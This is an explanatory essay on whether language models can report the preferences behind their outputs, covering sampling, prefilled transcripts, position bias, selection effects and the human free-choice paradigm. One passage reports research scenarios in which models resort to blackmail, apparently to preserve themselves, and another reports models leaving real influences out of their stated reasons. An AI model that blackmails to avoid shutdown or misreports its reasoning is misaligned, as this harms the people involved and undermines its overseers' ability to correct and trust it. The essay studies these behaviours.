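# Do language models know which preference produced their output?

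## What would it mean for a model to have written something because it preferred it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and chooses between alternatives when asked. It will also explain its choices. An explanation may report a preference that the model had before it answered, or one that it inferred from its answer afterward. Telling these two cases apart is a problem of self-knowledge, and psychologists were debating the human version decades before large language models existed.

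Suppose a user asks a model to say in one word whether it would rather write a poem about a harbour or a forest. The model answers "Forest". When the user asks why, it replies that forests are quiet and change slowly, and that a harbour would have led it to clichés about departure. Nothing in this explanation looks wrong, but the model may have produced "Forest" almost at random, and if it had produced "Harbour", it could have explained that answer equally well.

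In an exchange reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 compared two replies to a user and chose Response B because it at least tried to move towards a solution. The experimenter then spoke as if the model had preferred Response A and asked what made A stronger. The model argued for A and now called B confusing. Psychologists call this choice blindness, when someone fails to notice that the choice they are asked to explain is not the one they made. The model caught 99 of the 100 such switches in that pilot, though.

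### How an answer comes out

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the conversation so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the reply ends. The realised output is the answer the model actually produced, out of those it could have produced to the same prompt.

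Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Leave aside every word except "Harbour" and "Forest", and let "Harbour" score 0.4 higher. At temperature 1 the model writes "Harbour" about 60% of the time. At temperature 2 the figure falls to 55%, and at 0.5 it rises to 69%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the highest score, so "Harbour" comes out every time, exactly as it would if the model favoured harbours by 99 to 1. Researchers pick the setting to suit the job. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the transcripts that serve as illustrations come from temperature 0, and the responses behind the systematic comparisons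 come from temperature 1.

A model can favour "Harbour" over "Forest", with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and still write "Forest". In that case, a number from a random-number generator outside the network determines the choice. A complete explanation of why the model wrote "Forest" would have to mention that number, but the model has no record of it.

The follow-up question then reaches the model as part of a transcript. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the whole conversation again with each request. Anthropic tells developers to add the model's last reply to that history as an assistant message, so the model receives its own earlier answer as text. The developer can alter that text or include assistant turns that Claude didn't write.

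A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn so that it looks like the model's own output. Anthropic uses the word only when the conversation ends with an assistant message and the model continues it. Some of its models reject such requests with an error. In an experiment, an invented earlier turn serves the same purpose, because words the model did not write appear in the transcript as its own.

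Some information from before the answer remains available to the model afterwards. As a model processes text, it produces a pattern of internal activity at each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. In the usual design, this activity depends only on the text up to that point. When the model reads the transcript for the second time, it therefore recomputes (or fetches from a cache) the same activity at the end of the user's question from which it first computed 60 to 40. Text after the question, whether genuine or forged, doesn't change that activity. A later answer could draw on it, but experiments are needed to determine whether models do this.

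### What "prior preference" can mean

A model has a prior preference if it leans towards one option before it produces its output. This definition leaves open what the leaning is, and people who discuss the question switch between three answers.

A model's preference could be a stable tendency to choose one option over others. Researchers can measure this by giving the model the same choice in many fresh conversations, varying the wording and the order of the options, and counting how often it picks each one. This measured preference describes the model's behaviour without assuming anything about its internal workings. A preference could also be an internal state, meaning a pattern of activity, present before the first token of the answer, that favours one option on a particular occasion. A third candidate is the stated preference, which is what the model says when someone asks what it likes.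 That statement is also a sampled output, so the model might answer differently if asked again.

A model's internal state, its stable tendencies and its stated preference can all differ. Suppose a model has a strong habit of picking whichever option comes first. It writes "Harbour" in 80 of 100 conversations when the harbour comes first, and "Forest" in 80 of 100 when the forest does. Across both orders together, it has no tendency either way. But whenever the harbour comes first, the activity at the end of the question favours "Harbour" by four to one before the model has written anything. If the same model is asked which landscape it likes better, without being given options, it may well answer "forests" every time, because people who write about poetry often say so and it learned from their writing. So when it wrote "Harbour", an internal state did favour the word, though a habit of taking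 the first option is hardly a liking for harbours. The model had no stable tendency to choose harbours, and its own statement was that it preferred forests.

Conversely, a model may have a stable tendency but perhaps no corresponding state before the first token. For example, a model that opens its reply with a sentence of pleasantries might settle on an option only several tokens in, and do so reliably across hundreds of conversations. Wu, drawing on research into human choice, describes preferences as assembled while someone is eliciting them rather than retrieved from a stable store. If this is also true of models, the wording of the question helps form the preference.

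We also need to define "because". *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) gives a workable definition for a simpler case, in which a user suggests an answer along with the question. It counts the suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, but in at most one of four reruns without it. By analogy, an output came from a preference if a different preference would have made that output less likely. An experimenter can delete a suggestion from the prompt, but can't remove the model's leaning towards harbours that way, because no sentence in the prompt contains it. The remaining options are to count outputs over many samples, interfere with the network's internal activity, or ask the model, though it is disputed how much asking can tell us.

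### Three ways to arrive at the claim

A self-attribution is a model's claim that an output was its own, was intended, or came from a preference it had. (Zhou and colleagues use the term instead for naming the outside information that an answer depended on.) A probe is the follow-up question or other measurement that elicits the claim. When the probe is "why did you choose that?", the model could reach its reply in three ways.

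A model asked which preference produced its output could answer in three ways. It could read the output and infer a preference that fits, as anyone with the transcript could. It could reread the user's question, work out again what it would say, and compare that with the transcript. Or it could consult the internal state from before the output, which already represents what it was inclined to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* presents the second and third methods as two ends of a spectrum, since a model can look back at anything between the raw text and a nearly finished "intention". It does not count self-descriptions that a model could infer from its own earlier outputs as introspection.

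An experimenter can distinguish these routes by replacing the output and checking the model's answer when asked about it. Suppose the model leaned 60 to 40 towards the harbour and wrote "Harbour", and the experimenter changes the word before asking why the model chose it.

| Route | The transcript now has "Forest" | The transcript now has "Bread" | "Bread" again, and the experimenter has also planted the idea of bread in the activity before the answer |
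|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the output | Claims it and gives reasons for liking forests | Probably disowns it, since it does not answer the question | No change |
| Working out afresh | Admits it as possible, but reports a lean towards the harbour | Disowns it | No change |
| Consulting the earlier state | Admits it as possible, but reports a lean towards the harbour | Disowns it | Claims it |

A model that denies writing "Bread" has shown very little, because a careful reader of the transcript would also conclude that the model didn't write it. A plausible replacement is more informative, but it only separates reading from the other two routes, and it does so through what the model reports about its leaning. Whether the model claims authorship doesn't help, because a forged "Forest" and a genuine one leave identical transcripts, from which the model computes identical probabilities for its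 reply. A model in this position therefore can't detect forgery as such and can at most judge how likely it was to have written the word.

To tell whether a model is consulting its internal state or working out an answer afresh, experimenters have to change that state without changing the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes such an experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenters filled in "bread", which had nothing to do with the sentence. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When the experimenters added the activity pattern for "bread" to the network at a point before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended and made up a story about why it had come to mind. We would expect the model to claim the word as intended if it was consulting its internal state.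 But consulting doesn't explain the story, because there was no real episode to report.

### The same doubt about people

People also invent explanations for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by, as if for a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

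In a companion study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the average rate of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Almost no one gave the word pairs as a reason, though nearly all could still recite them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Any given student's explanation may be true, because on average half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. Only the comparison between groups shows that the cue had an effect.

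Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than remembering the process that led to it. Weave and sheerness sound like reasons for liking a pair of stockings, while its position on a table does not. The best evidence comes from a study that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, in which participants read a job applicant's file, rated her on four qualities and then said how five details in the file had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect such ratings. The two sets of answers correlated at between .77 and .99. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the true effects at .94, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (.98). For liking, the participants' reports correlated with the true effects at −.31. Nisbett and Wilson concluded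 that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same standard suits a model, whose explanation should be more accurate than one from a reader who has only the transcript.

They acknowledged that position may have been one cause among several, so a shopper who named something else was not simply wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. Zhou and colleagues found a version of the second problem in language models. They told eleven leading models to end each answer with a line naming what they had relied on. Nine of the models named the user's suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases in which it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases in which it had made no difference. These results resemble those of the stockings study, but a model can leave out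 of its answer an influence it has just identified in its reasoning. When the researchers trained a smaller model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, it distinguished real influence from mere agreement fairly well in that reasoning (0.74, where 0.50 is chance) but still scored 0.50 in its final answer.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, raises a more basic objection. It argues that sceptics have taken the causes of a decision for the object of introspection, when the proper object is the deciding itself. A shopper who doesn't know that position swayed her may still know that she preferred the pair on the right. The objection is fair, and it means that asking a model whether it had a preference is different from asking what caused that preference. Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers bears mostly on the second question.

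The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he stated most fully in 1972, raises doubt about the preference itself. Bem held that people learn their own attitudes partly as they would learn someone else's, by watching what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. When the inner signs are weak or ambiguous, they are in no better position than an onlooker. Someone unsure whether she likes olives notices that she has eaten half the bowl and concludes that she does. If her host had been pressing them on her, she would be less likely to conclude that. This is the reading route, and it predicts that a model's claim of preference, if it rests on reading, should weaken when the transcript offers another explanation for the output, such as an instruction to pick the forest.

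In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson recount, students wrote essays against their own opinions in conditions that led them to feel they had chosen to, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week earlier, when their opinions had been recorded. Students in the control group remembered correctly, but those whose opinions had shifted reported that they had held the new opinion all along. If a model infers its preferences from its answers, it should make the same kind of mistake, reporting a preference that formed after the output as one that came before it.

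## How much does a single output reveal about the preference behind it?

Someone who asks a model why it wrote "Forest" usually has one answer to go on, and a model that merely reads the transcript has no more than that. Both have to reason from a single draw back to the leaning behind it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that inference. If L is a possible leaning and A is the answer that appeared,

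P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / P(A).

If the model outputs A, the chance that it had leaning L is the chance that L produces A, times how common L is, divided by how often A appears overall.

In an invented example, an experimenter asks a model many questions, each with two options, A and B. The model picks A 90% of the time on a quarter of the questions and 10% of the time on another quarter. On the remaining half it is indifferent and picks A 50% of the time. Across all the questions, it picks A half the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). If it answers A to one of them, the chance that it favoured A on that question is 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 45%. There is a 50% chance that it was indifferent and a 5% chance that it favoured B but picked A anyway. If the model explained every answer by saying it preferred the option it picked, it would be wrong 55% of the time. If the experimenter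 asks the same question in a fresh conversation, there is a 66% chance that the model picks A again.

The probability of indifference is still 50%, as it was before the model answered. When leanings towards A and towards B are equally common, one answer is evidence of which way any leaning points, but not of whether the model has one. When one leaning is more common than the other, an answer gives only a little evidence of whether the model has a leaning. A model certain to write A is only twice as likely to write it as an indifferent model, so a single answer can at most double the odds of a leaning towards A over indifference.

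The result therefore depends mostly on how many questions of this kind leave the model indifferent, which no transcript contains. Temperature also matters, since odds of 9 to 1 at temperature 1 become 3 to 1 at temperature 2 and 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5. The table varies one factor at a time and gives the chances after a single A.

| Invented case | Favoured A | Indifferent | Favoured B | A again in a fresh sample |
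|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the questions indifferent, temperature 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 66% |
| 10% of the questions indifferent, temperature 1 | 81% | 10% | 9% | 79% |
| 90% of the questions indifferent, temperature 1 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 53% |
| Half indifferent, temperature 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 74% |
| Half indifferent, temperature 2 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 56% |

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that drawing a token is equivalent to a model of choice from economics, in which each option i gets a total U_i = u_i + T × ε_i and the option with the highest total is chosen. Here u_i is the option's score, T is the temperature and ε_i is a random shock from a fixed bell-like distribution (the Gumbel). The score acts as the option's utility, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

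Lowering the temperature reduces noise in a model's outputs, but it also makes a slight preference look like a strong one. Repeating a question at temperature 0 shows only that the software is consistent.

### Asking again

The obvious check is to draw more answers. In the invented case, nine As out of ten answers raise the chance that the model favoured A to 95%. Seven out of ten looks like a preference as well, but here it leaves an 80% chance of indifference, because a 90% leaning would rarely slip three times. (The invented case has no 70% leanings. Where those exist, seven As would point to them.)

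How often repeated sampling overturns the impression given by a single answer depends on the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an audit in which each model answered each of 60 items 33 times. In 82.7% of item-model pairs, all 33 answers agreed. A model that favored one answer 90% of the time would give it 33 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so most of these leanings must have been stronger than 90%, and a single answer would nearly always have revealed them. The results differ for questions of taste, as later figures in this section show.

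However, sending the same prompt again also repeats whatever else in it pushed the model towards its answer. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that replaying 493 identical requests to Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the options instead of text, gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order of the two options changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The answers in those pairs were repeatable but did not come from a preference for what the options contained.

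This is why careful studies also vary the prompt. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests each model on every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random option labels and several samples per combination. The result is a measured preference in the sense used here.

### When position decides

The simplest way to detect a position effect is to offer two equivalent options. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios with equal expected return and equal risk, labeled A and B, at temperature 1. Nine of the twelve, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of the two labels more than 95% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42. An experimenter who asked GPT-4o ten times without swapping the portfolios would have seen what looked like a stable preference for one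 portfolio.

Position mattered less once the options differed. Buchanan and Foster showed seven openly available models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often the same slot won both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs when the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. Position works as a tie-breaker here, deciding the choice most often when the model's preference is weakest.

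With answers in both orders, the two influences come apart by simple algebra. Let d₁ be the log-odds of "Harbour" when it comes first and d₂ the log-odds when it comes second. If v is the leaning towards harbours and b is the advantage of first place, then d₁ = v + b and d₂ = v − b, so

v = (d₁ + d₂) / 2 and b = (d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Suppose the model writes "Harbour" 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The odds are 9 and 1.5. The leaning v corresponds to odds of about 3.7, or a probability of 79%, and first place multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Buchanan and Foster use an equivalent correction, but they found that the position effect b was larger on some menus than on others, so an estimate from one set of questions may not apply to another.

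The effect of option order varies from one model to another. When models chose between pairs of texts in the data behind *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40% across 27 runs. *PerSo* (2026), which asked models to choose between two persuaders in random order, found a much smaller effect: 12 of 15 models took the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a product's position in the list strongly affected what three models chose when shopping on a user's behalf, but each model favoured different positions.

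Since A usually labels the first option, a model that favors the letter "A" can appear to favor the first position. Researchers disagree about which matters more. *GYROval* (2026) describes a 2024 study that attributed the bias to the letters, in which LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% on 1,000 balanced questions with four options. On the legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), position mattered most and the label second. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes, and a Qwen model that judges pictures still chose the first picture in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread. So position clearly has its own effect, though the letters may add to it.

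A habit of writing "A" could plausibly interfere after a model has settled on an option's content but before it has settled on the letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models answering multiple-choice questions. Just after the last option, the classifiers could already predict which option's content the model would choose, but they could predict the letter only nearer the answer.

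In one example in *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever came first. When the amount was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car in both. The proposed interpretation is that "always pick A" is a strategy the model has learned for expressing indifference when it must choose. In support, treating such cases as even splits improved predictions of many models' other choices. But the predictions would also improve if being listed first gave an option a slight advantage that settled close calls, so the result does not require a learned signal. On either interpretation, an "A" for the $3,000 is no evidence that GPT-4o preferred the money to the car, and if it cited the flexibility of cash to explain its answer, it would be giving a reason for a choice that was decided by position.

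Pooling the two orders can create the opposite illusion. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that if a model habitually picks the first option, its choice rate averages to 50% across the two orders. This looks like indifference, even though the order determines nearly every answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model explaining a choice of this sort. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity, saying it had been "a big hit". When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as it would by picking at random. The show was presumably just as famous in last place.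 Being last may itself make a show less likely to be picked, which would hide some influence of fame, and this is one example that the researchers selected for discussion. Still, if the model had claimed to like the show, that claim would have reflected the show's position in the list.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position on the choice became several times larger in three of them. In the fourth, the effect changed direction and also grew. They suggest that the reasoning may rationalise the bias rather than reduce it.

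### Answers that someone picked out

So far the answer has been a random draw, but many of the answers people see were selected from several samples. An answer that a model gives 10% of the time appears at least once in ten samples with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so someone looking for that answer will usually find it within ten tries.

Best-of-N selection does this automatically. Software draws N replies to the same prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the top one. Suppose N is ten and the scorer prefers B, so the user sees B if any of the ten replies is B. In the invented case, a model that favours A will still appear to have chosen B 65% of the time, and an indifferent model will do so almost always. Applying Bayes' rule now requires the chance that B is *shown* given each leaning, rather than the chance that the model writes it. Seeing B raises the chance that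 the model favoured B from 25% to 27% and the chance that it was indifferent from 50% to 55%, and lowers the chance that it favoured A from 25% to 18%. The user therefore learns almost nothing about the model from the selected answer, but quite a lot about the scorer.

The follow-up question makes this worse, because the transcript contains only the winning reply. It omits the other nine and doesn't show that a scorer chose among them. If the model infers its preference from the transcript, it will mistake the scorer's preference for its own. Working out the answer again would at most show that B was unlikely, because a reply the scorer selected looks the same as an unlikely one sampled by chance.

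People who publish transcripts also select which outputs readers see. A reply that comes up once in a thousand runs on average has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts, and it may be the only one they think is worth sharing. Readers can't correct for this selection if they don't know the number of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues select by design, because their method searches tens of thousands of prompts for unexpected behaviour. They provide twenty randomly chosen cases alongside four hand-picked ones, so that readers can see what an ordinary case looks like.

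Selected transcripts can also contain a statement of motive that seems to explain the output but had little effect on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Some contain sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and anyone shown one such trace would think the motive obvious. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 new continuations from that point and looked for those in which its content never reappeared. Without the sentences about survival, the outcomes hardly changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes was 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means identical. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.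 Removing the sentences about survival would not remove an underlying leaning towards self-preservation, which could still have influenced the models without being put into words, but those sentences were poor evidence for it.

### What a consistency filter keeps

Experimenters who want real preferences can instead discard the questions on which the model wavers. One such filter keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer to seven wordings of it. If the answers are independent draws, a question on which the model is indifferent passes with probability 2 × 0.5⁷, about 1.6%. A question on which it favors one answer 90% of the time passes with probability 0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷, about 48%. In the invented case, the filter keeps a quarter of all questions and cuts the indifferent share from 50% to 3%.

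That is useful because the experimenter now knows which option the model favours and can insert the other one as the model's own answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this filter to prepare such a test. Between 346 and 673 of their 1,527 low-stakes questions passed, depending on the model, so each model wavered or declined to commit at least once in seven tries on more than half of the questions. A filter can also raise the quality of the choices that remain. *When the Judge Acts* kept only the prompts on which the picture judge chose the same image in every order. This left 46% of the prompts and raised the judge's advantage over a random pick from 0.047 to 0.123.

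The picture filter changes the order of the options, but the seven rewordings in the rewording filter may not. If they don't, a model that always picks the first option will pass every time without having any preference. Wang and colleagues' instructions for rewording did not ask for a change of order, and coffee came before tea in all their examples. Some of the preferences that passed could therefore be habits of picking an option by its position, and the rewording filter cannot show how many.

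The filter also changes how much a correct self-attribution reveals. A model with no self-knowledge that always claims a preference for whatever it has just written would be right 45% of the time on the full set of invented questions, but 87% of the time on fresh answers to the questions that pass. Its score rises because the filter removes most of the questions on which this habit gives the wrong answer, including nearly all of those where "I had no preference" would have been correct. The filter also removes most questions with mild preferences, since a 70% leaning passes only 8% of the time. An experiment on the remaining questions can still test whether a model spots an answer that contradicts a firm leaning, but not whether it knows a firm leaning from a weak one or from none.

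That requires keeping the questions that the filter removes. Macar and colleagues did so in another part of their work, because their method needed answers that varied. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and selected eight for which the decision varied. On average, the model chose to interview the candidate in 46.3% of runs, so a candidate rejected in one run might well get an interview in the next. Yet the model gave reasons in each run. In some runs it cited an earlier job that was too senior. In others it mentioned details irrelevant to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, which tended to count against the candidate.

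The researchers compared the rate of yes answers before and after each kind of sentence and found that some of these reasons reliably shifted the decision. Which reason came up was partly chance, but it then helped produce the answer. As with *Phineas and Ferb*, all of this happened before the model answered, so neither case shows what it would say to a follow-up question. If it later said it had rejected the candidate as overqualified, it could be naming a real influence on that answer. But a claim that it consistently prefers less senior candidates would need evidence from the other 99 runs.

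## How can selection make a choice seem to have changed a preference?

The calculations so far held a model's leaning fixed while its answers varied, but choosing an option could also make a person or a model like it more. Psychologists have tested people for this since 1956. For more than fifty years, their standard experiment contained a selection effect that produces the expected result even when nobody's preferences change.

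### The free-choice experiment

Jack Brehm, a student of the psychologist Leon Festinger, designed the experiment. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists add the rise and the fall and call the total the spread. Someone who rates a toaster and a hairdryer 5 each, chooses the toaster, and then rates them 6 and 4 has a spread of 2.

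Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the spread as relief from discomfort. The hairdryer's good points and the toaster's bad points clash with the choice, so people play them down. Bem's self-perception theory also predicts a spread, because people infer from taking the toaster that they must like it. In both theories, choosing causes the change. Dozens of studies repeated Brehm's result, and others reported similar effects in four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and patients with amnesia.

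### What the first rating missed

Chen and Risen (2010) objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that people also choose what they already like. A rating measures liking imprecisely, so someone who gives two items the same rating probably still likes one a little more. That item is more likely to be chosen and to get the higher rating next time. Researchers who sort items into "chosen" and "rejected" are therefore sorting them by a difference that the first rating missed.

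A choice can seem to have changed a preference when it only reveals one that already existed. In the study of children and monkeys, Egan, Santos and Bloom gave each participant three items that the participant seemed to like equally. After a child picked A over B, they offered the child B or C, expecting an even split unless rejecting B had made the child like it less. The children took B 37% of the time, compared with 53% in a control group that had received A without choosing it. But if each child had a slight order of preference from the start, picking A over B leaves three likely orders, ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of them, so children should take B only about a third of the time even if their preferences never changed.

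A worked example shows how large the effect can be when people rate items. Suppose a person's true liking for each item never changes, and these likings have variance 1 across items. Each rating is the true liking plus a random error with variance 1. The choice depends on the true liking for each item plus another random error with variance 1. All the errors are independent, and both the likings and the errors follow a bell curve.

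Take two items with the same first rating, and let d be the true liking for one minus the true liking for the other. Across all pairs, d has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The difference between two ratings equals d plus an error that also has variance 2. Knowing that this difference came out as zero narrows d to a bell curve around zero with variance

(2 × 2) / (2 + 2) = 1.

Equal ratings have therefore removed only half of the variance in d. The person now takes the first item if d + c is above zero, where c is the combined choice error for the two items and has variance 2. The sum d + c has variance 3, and its covariance with d is 1. For bell curves centred on zero, the average of d when d + c is positive is

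√(2/π) × 1/√3 ≈ 0.46.

The second rating adds new errors that average zero, so the chosen item's second rating is on average 0.46 standard deviations of true liking higher than the rejected item's. By symmetry, this holds whichever item the person takes. The choice doesn't have to be very accurate to produce this gap, since people in this example take the item they truly like better in only 70% of such pairs.

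The effect depends on error in the first rating and on some link between liking and choice. If ratings were exact, two items with equal ratings would be equally liked, and the choice between them would reveal no difference in liking. If people chose by tossing a coin, the chosen item would, on average, be liked no more than the other.

Brehm had a control group that rated the items twice without choosing. He couldn't know which item they would have taken, so he measured the change in the gap between the higher-rated and lower-rated items. To make the choosing group comparable, he left out the 21% who had taken the lower-rated item. Suppose the first ratings in the worked example were 1 apart instead of equal. The control group's second ratings would be 0.50 apart on average, because half of the original gap was probably error. Among choosers who took the higher-rated item, the average would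 be 0.86. This difference arises only because the choosing group excludes people who took the lower-rated item, while the control group still includes people who would have taken it.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

The spread in the worked example shrinks as the first ratings move apart, and eventually it becomes negative.

| Difference in first ratings | How often people take the higher-rated item | Average difference in second ratings, ignoring the choice | Average spread, with liking fixed |
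|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 72% | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 81% | 1.50 | −0.60 |

When two items' ratings are far apart, part of the gap is usually error, so the ratings tend to be closer together when people rate the items again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Most people also choose the higher-rated item in such a pair, so the choice adds little information beyond the first ratings.

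Dissonance theory predicts that the ratings of two items will spread further apart after a close choice than after an easy one, and Brehm found that pattern. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated an experiment with ten participants and 80 items 10,000 times, using preferences that never changed. Ratings still spread apart for pairs that had been rated equally, but barely did for pairs more than two points apart on a ten-point scale. Brehm's pattern therefore isn't evidence of whether choosing changed anything.

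Their simulation also reproduced a more detailed prediction of dissonance theory. With two attractive items, most of the spread came from the rejected item's rating falling, and with two unattractive items, most of it came from the chosen item's rating rising. The theory predicts this because people need to justify giving up something good or accepting something bad. Regression to the mean produces the same pattern without any justification. Two items with high ratings probably both got them partly by luck, so both ratings tend to fall, and the rejected item's rating falls further.

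In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) found a mistake in Chen and Risen's theorem that the spread is positive whatever the difference in first ratings. The proof assumes that, ignoring the choice, the second ratings will differ on average by as much as the first, but in the table above they differ by half as much. In Alós-Ferrer and Shi's counterexample, ratings are never more than one point off and people usually choose what they like. When the first ratings are two points apart, the expected spread is negative at every level of error the example allows. They also give a case in which the theorem fails in the version from Chen and Risen's appendix, which tried to deal with regression by comparing choosers with a control group. However, they prove that the spread is always positive when the first ratings are equal, provided that errors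 are independent and equal ratings don't guarantee equal liking.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the classic experiments still point to a real change in preference. They argue that if the artefact can be positive or negative, it should have produced many negative spreads, but decades of research found positive ones. This argument gives their conclusion only limited support, because experimenters mostly used close pairs, for which the artefact is positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also acknowledge that researchers who found a negative spread may not have published it.

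The positive and negative cases cancel exactly if the first ratings aren't used to select the pair. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, prove this for an experiment in which everyone chooses between the same two items, picked before anyone rates them. If preferences don't change, a person's two ratings are draws from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change any probabilities. But the swap turns each rise into a fall and so reverses the sign of the spread. The average spread therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero. In their simulation with twelve items, the spread was 0.70 places for the items ranked sixth and seventh and −1.03 for those ranked first and twelfth, and it summed to zero over all 66 pairs.

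### Putting the choice last

The derivation of the 0.46 doesn't depend on when the choice takes place. The choice and the second rating are both imperfect measures of the same liking, so they tend to agree whichever comes first. People who rate the items twice and then choose should show the same spread, even though their choice can't have affected either rating. Chen and Risen used this order as their control. The spread in the group that chooses last measures the artefact, and any additional spread in the group that chooses between the ratings is evidence that choosing changed something.

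In Chen and Risen's first study, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen art prints, then ranked them again. Half chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. Between the two rankings, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one among students who chose before the second ranking, and 1.75 among those who chose after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Eleven of the students who chose last took the print they had first ranked ninth, and they had already moved it up an average of 3.36 places relative to the other print before choosing. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in Brehm's way, they got what looked like a significant effect of choosing (p = 0.046).

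Each student in that study made twelve choices and expected to take home only one of the prints they chose, so they may have felt little need to justify any single choice. In the second study, 100 students were promised the print they picked. This time the spread was 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who hadn't. The one-place difference is weak evidence that choosing had a real effect (p = 0.06). The classic design would have attributed all 1.94 places to choosing, although nearly half of that spread appeared in students who hadn't yet chosen.

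This control also weakens the evidence from patients with amnesia. In 2001, Lieberman and colleagues reported a spread in these patients, which suggested that a choice can change people's preferences even if they don't remember it. But the ratings of Chen and Risen's control group also spread, before they had made the choice. Similarly, a model that rates options again in a fresh conversation has no record of its choice, but its ratings could still spread.

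Some of the spread before the choice could come from students' liking for the prints drifting between the two rankings, rather than from error in the first. Chen and Risen argue that drift can't be the whole explanation, because the first ranking helped predict the choice even when the second was known. Their counts don't support that argument. Of the 40 students who chose last, 31 still ranked the original seventh print above the ninth the second time, and 28 of them took it. The other nine had reversed the order, and eight of them took the original ninth. The second ranking therefore predicted the choice about as well when it disagreed with the first as when it agreed. Even so, the classic design can't show that choosing changed a preference, because this kind of drift would have happened without the choice.

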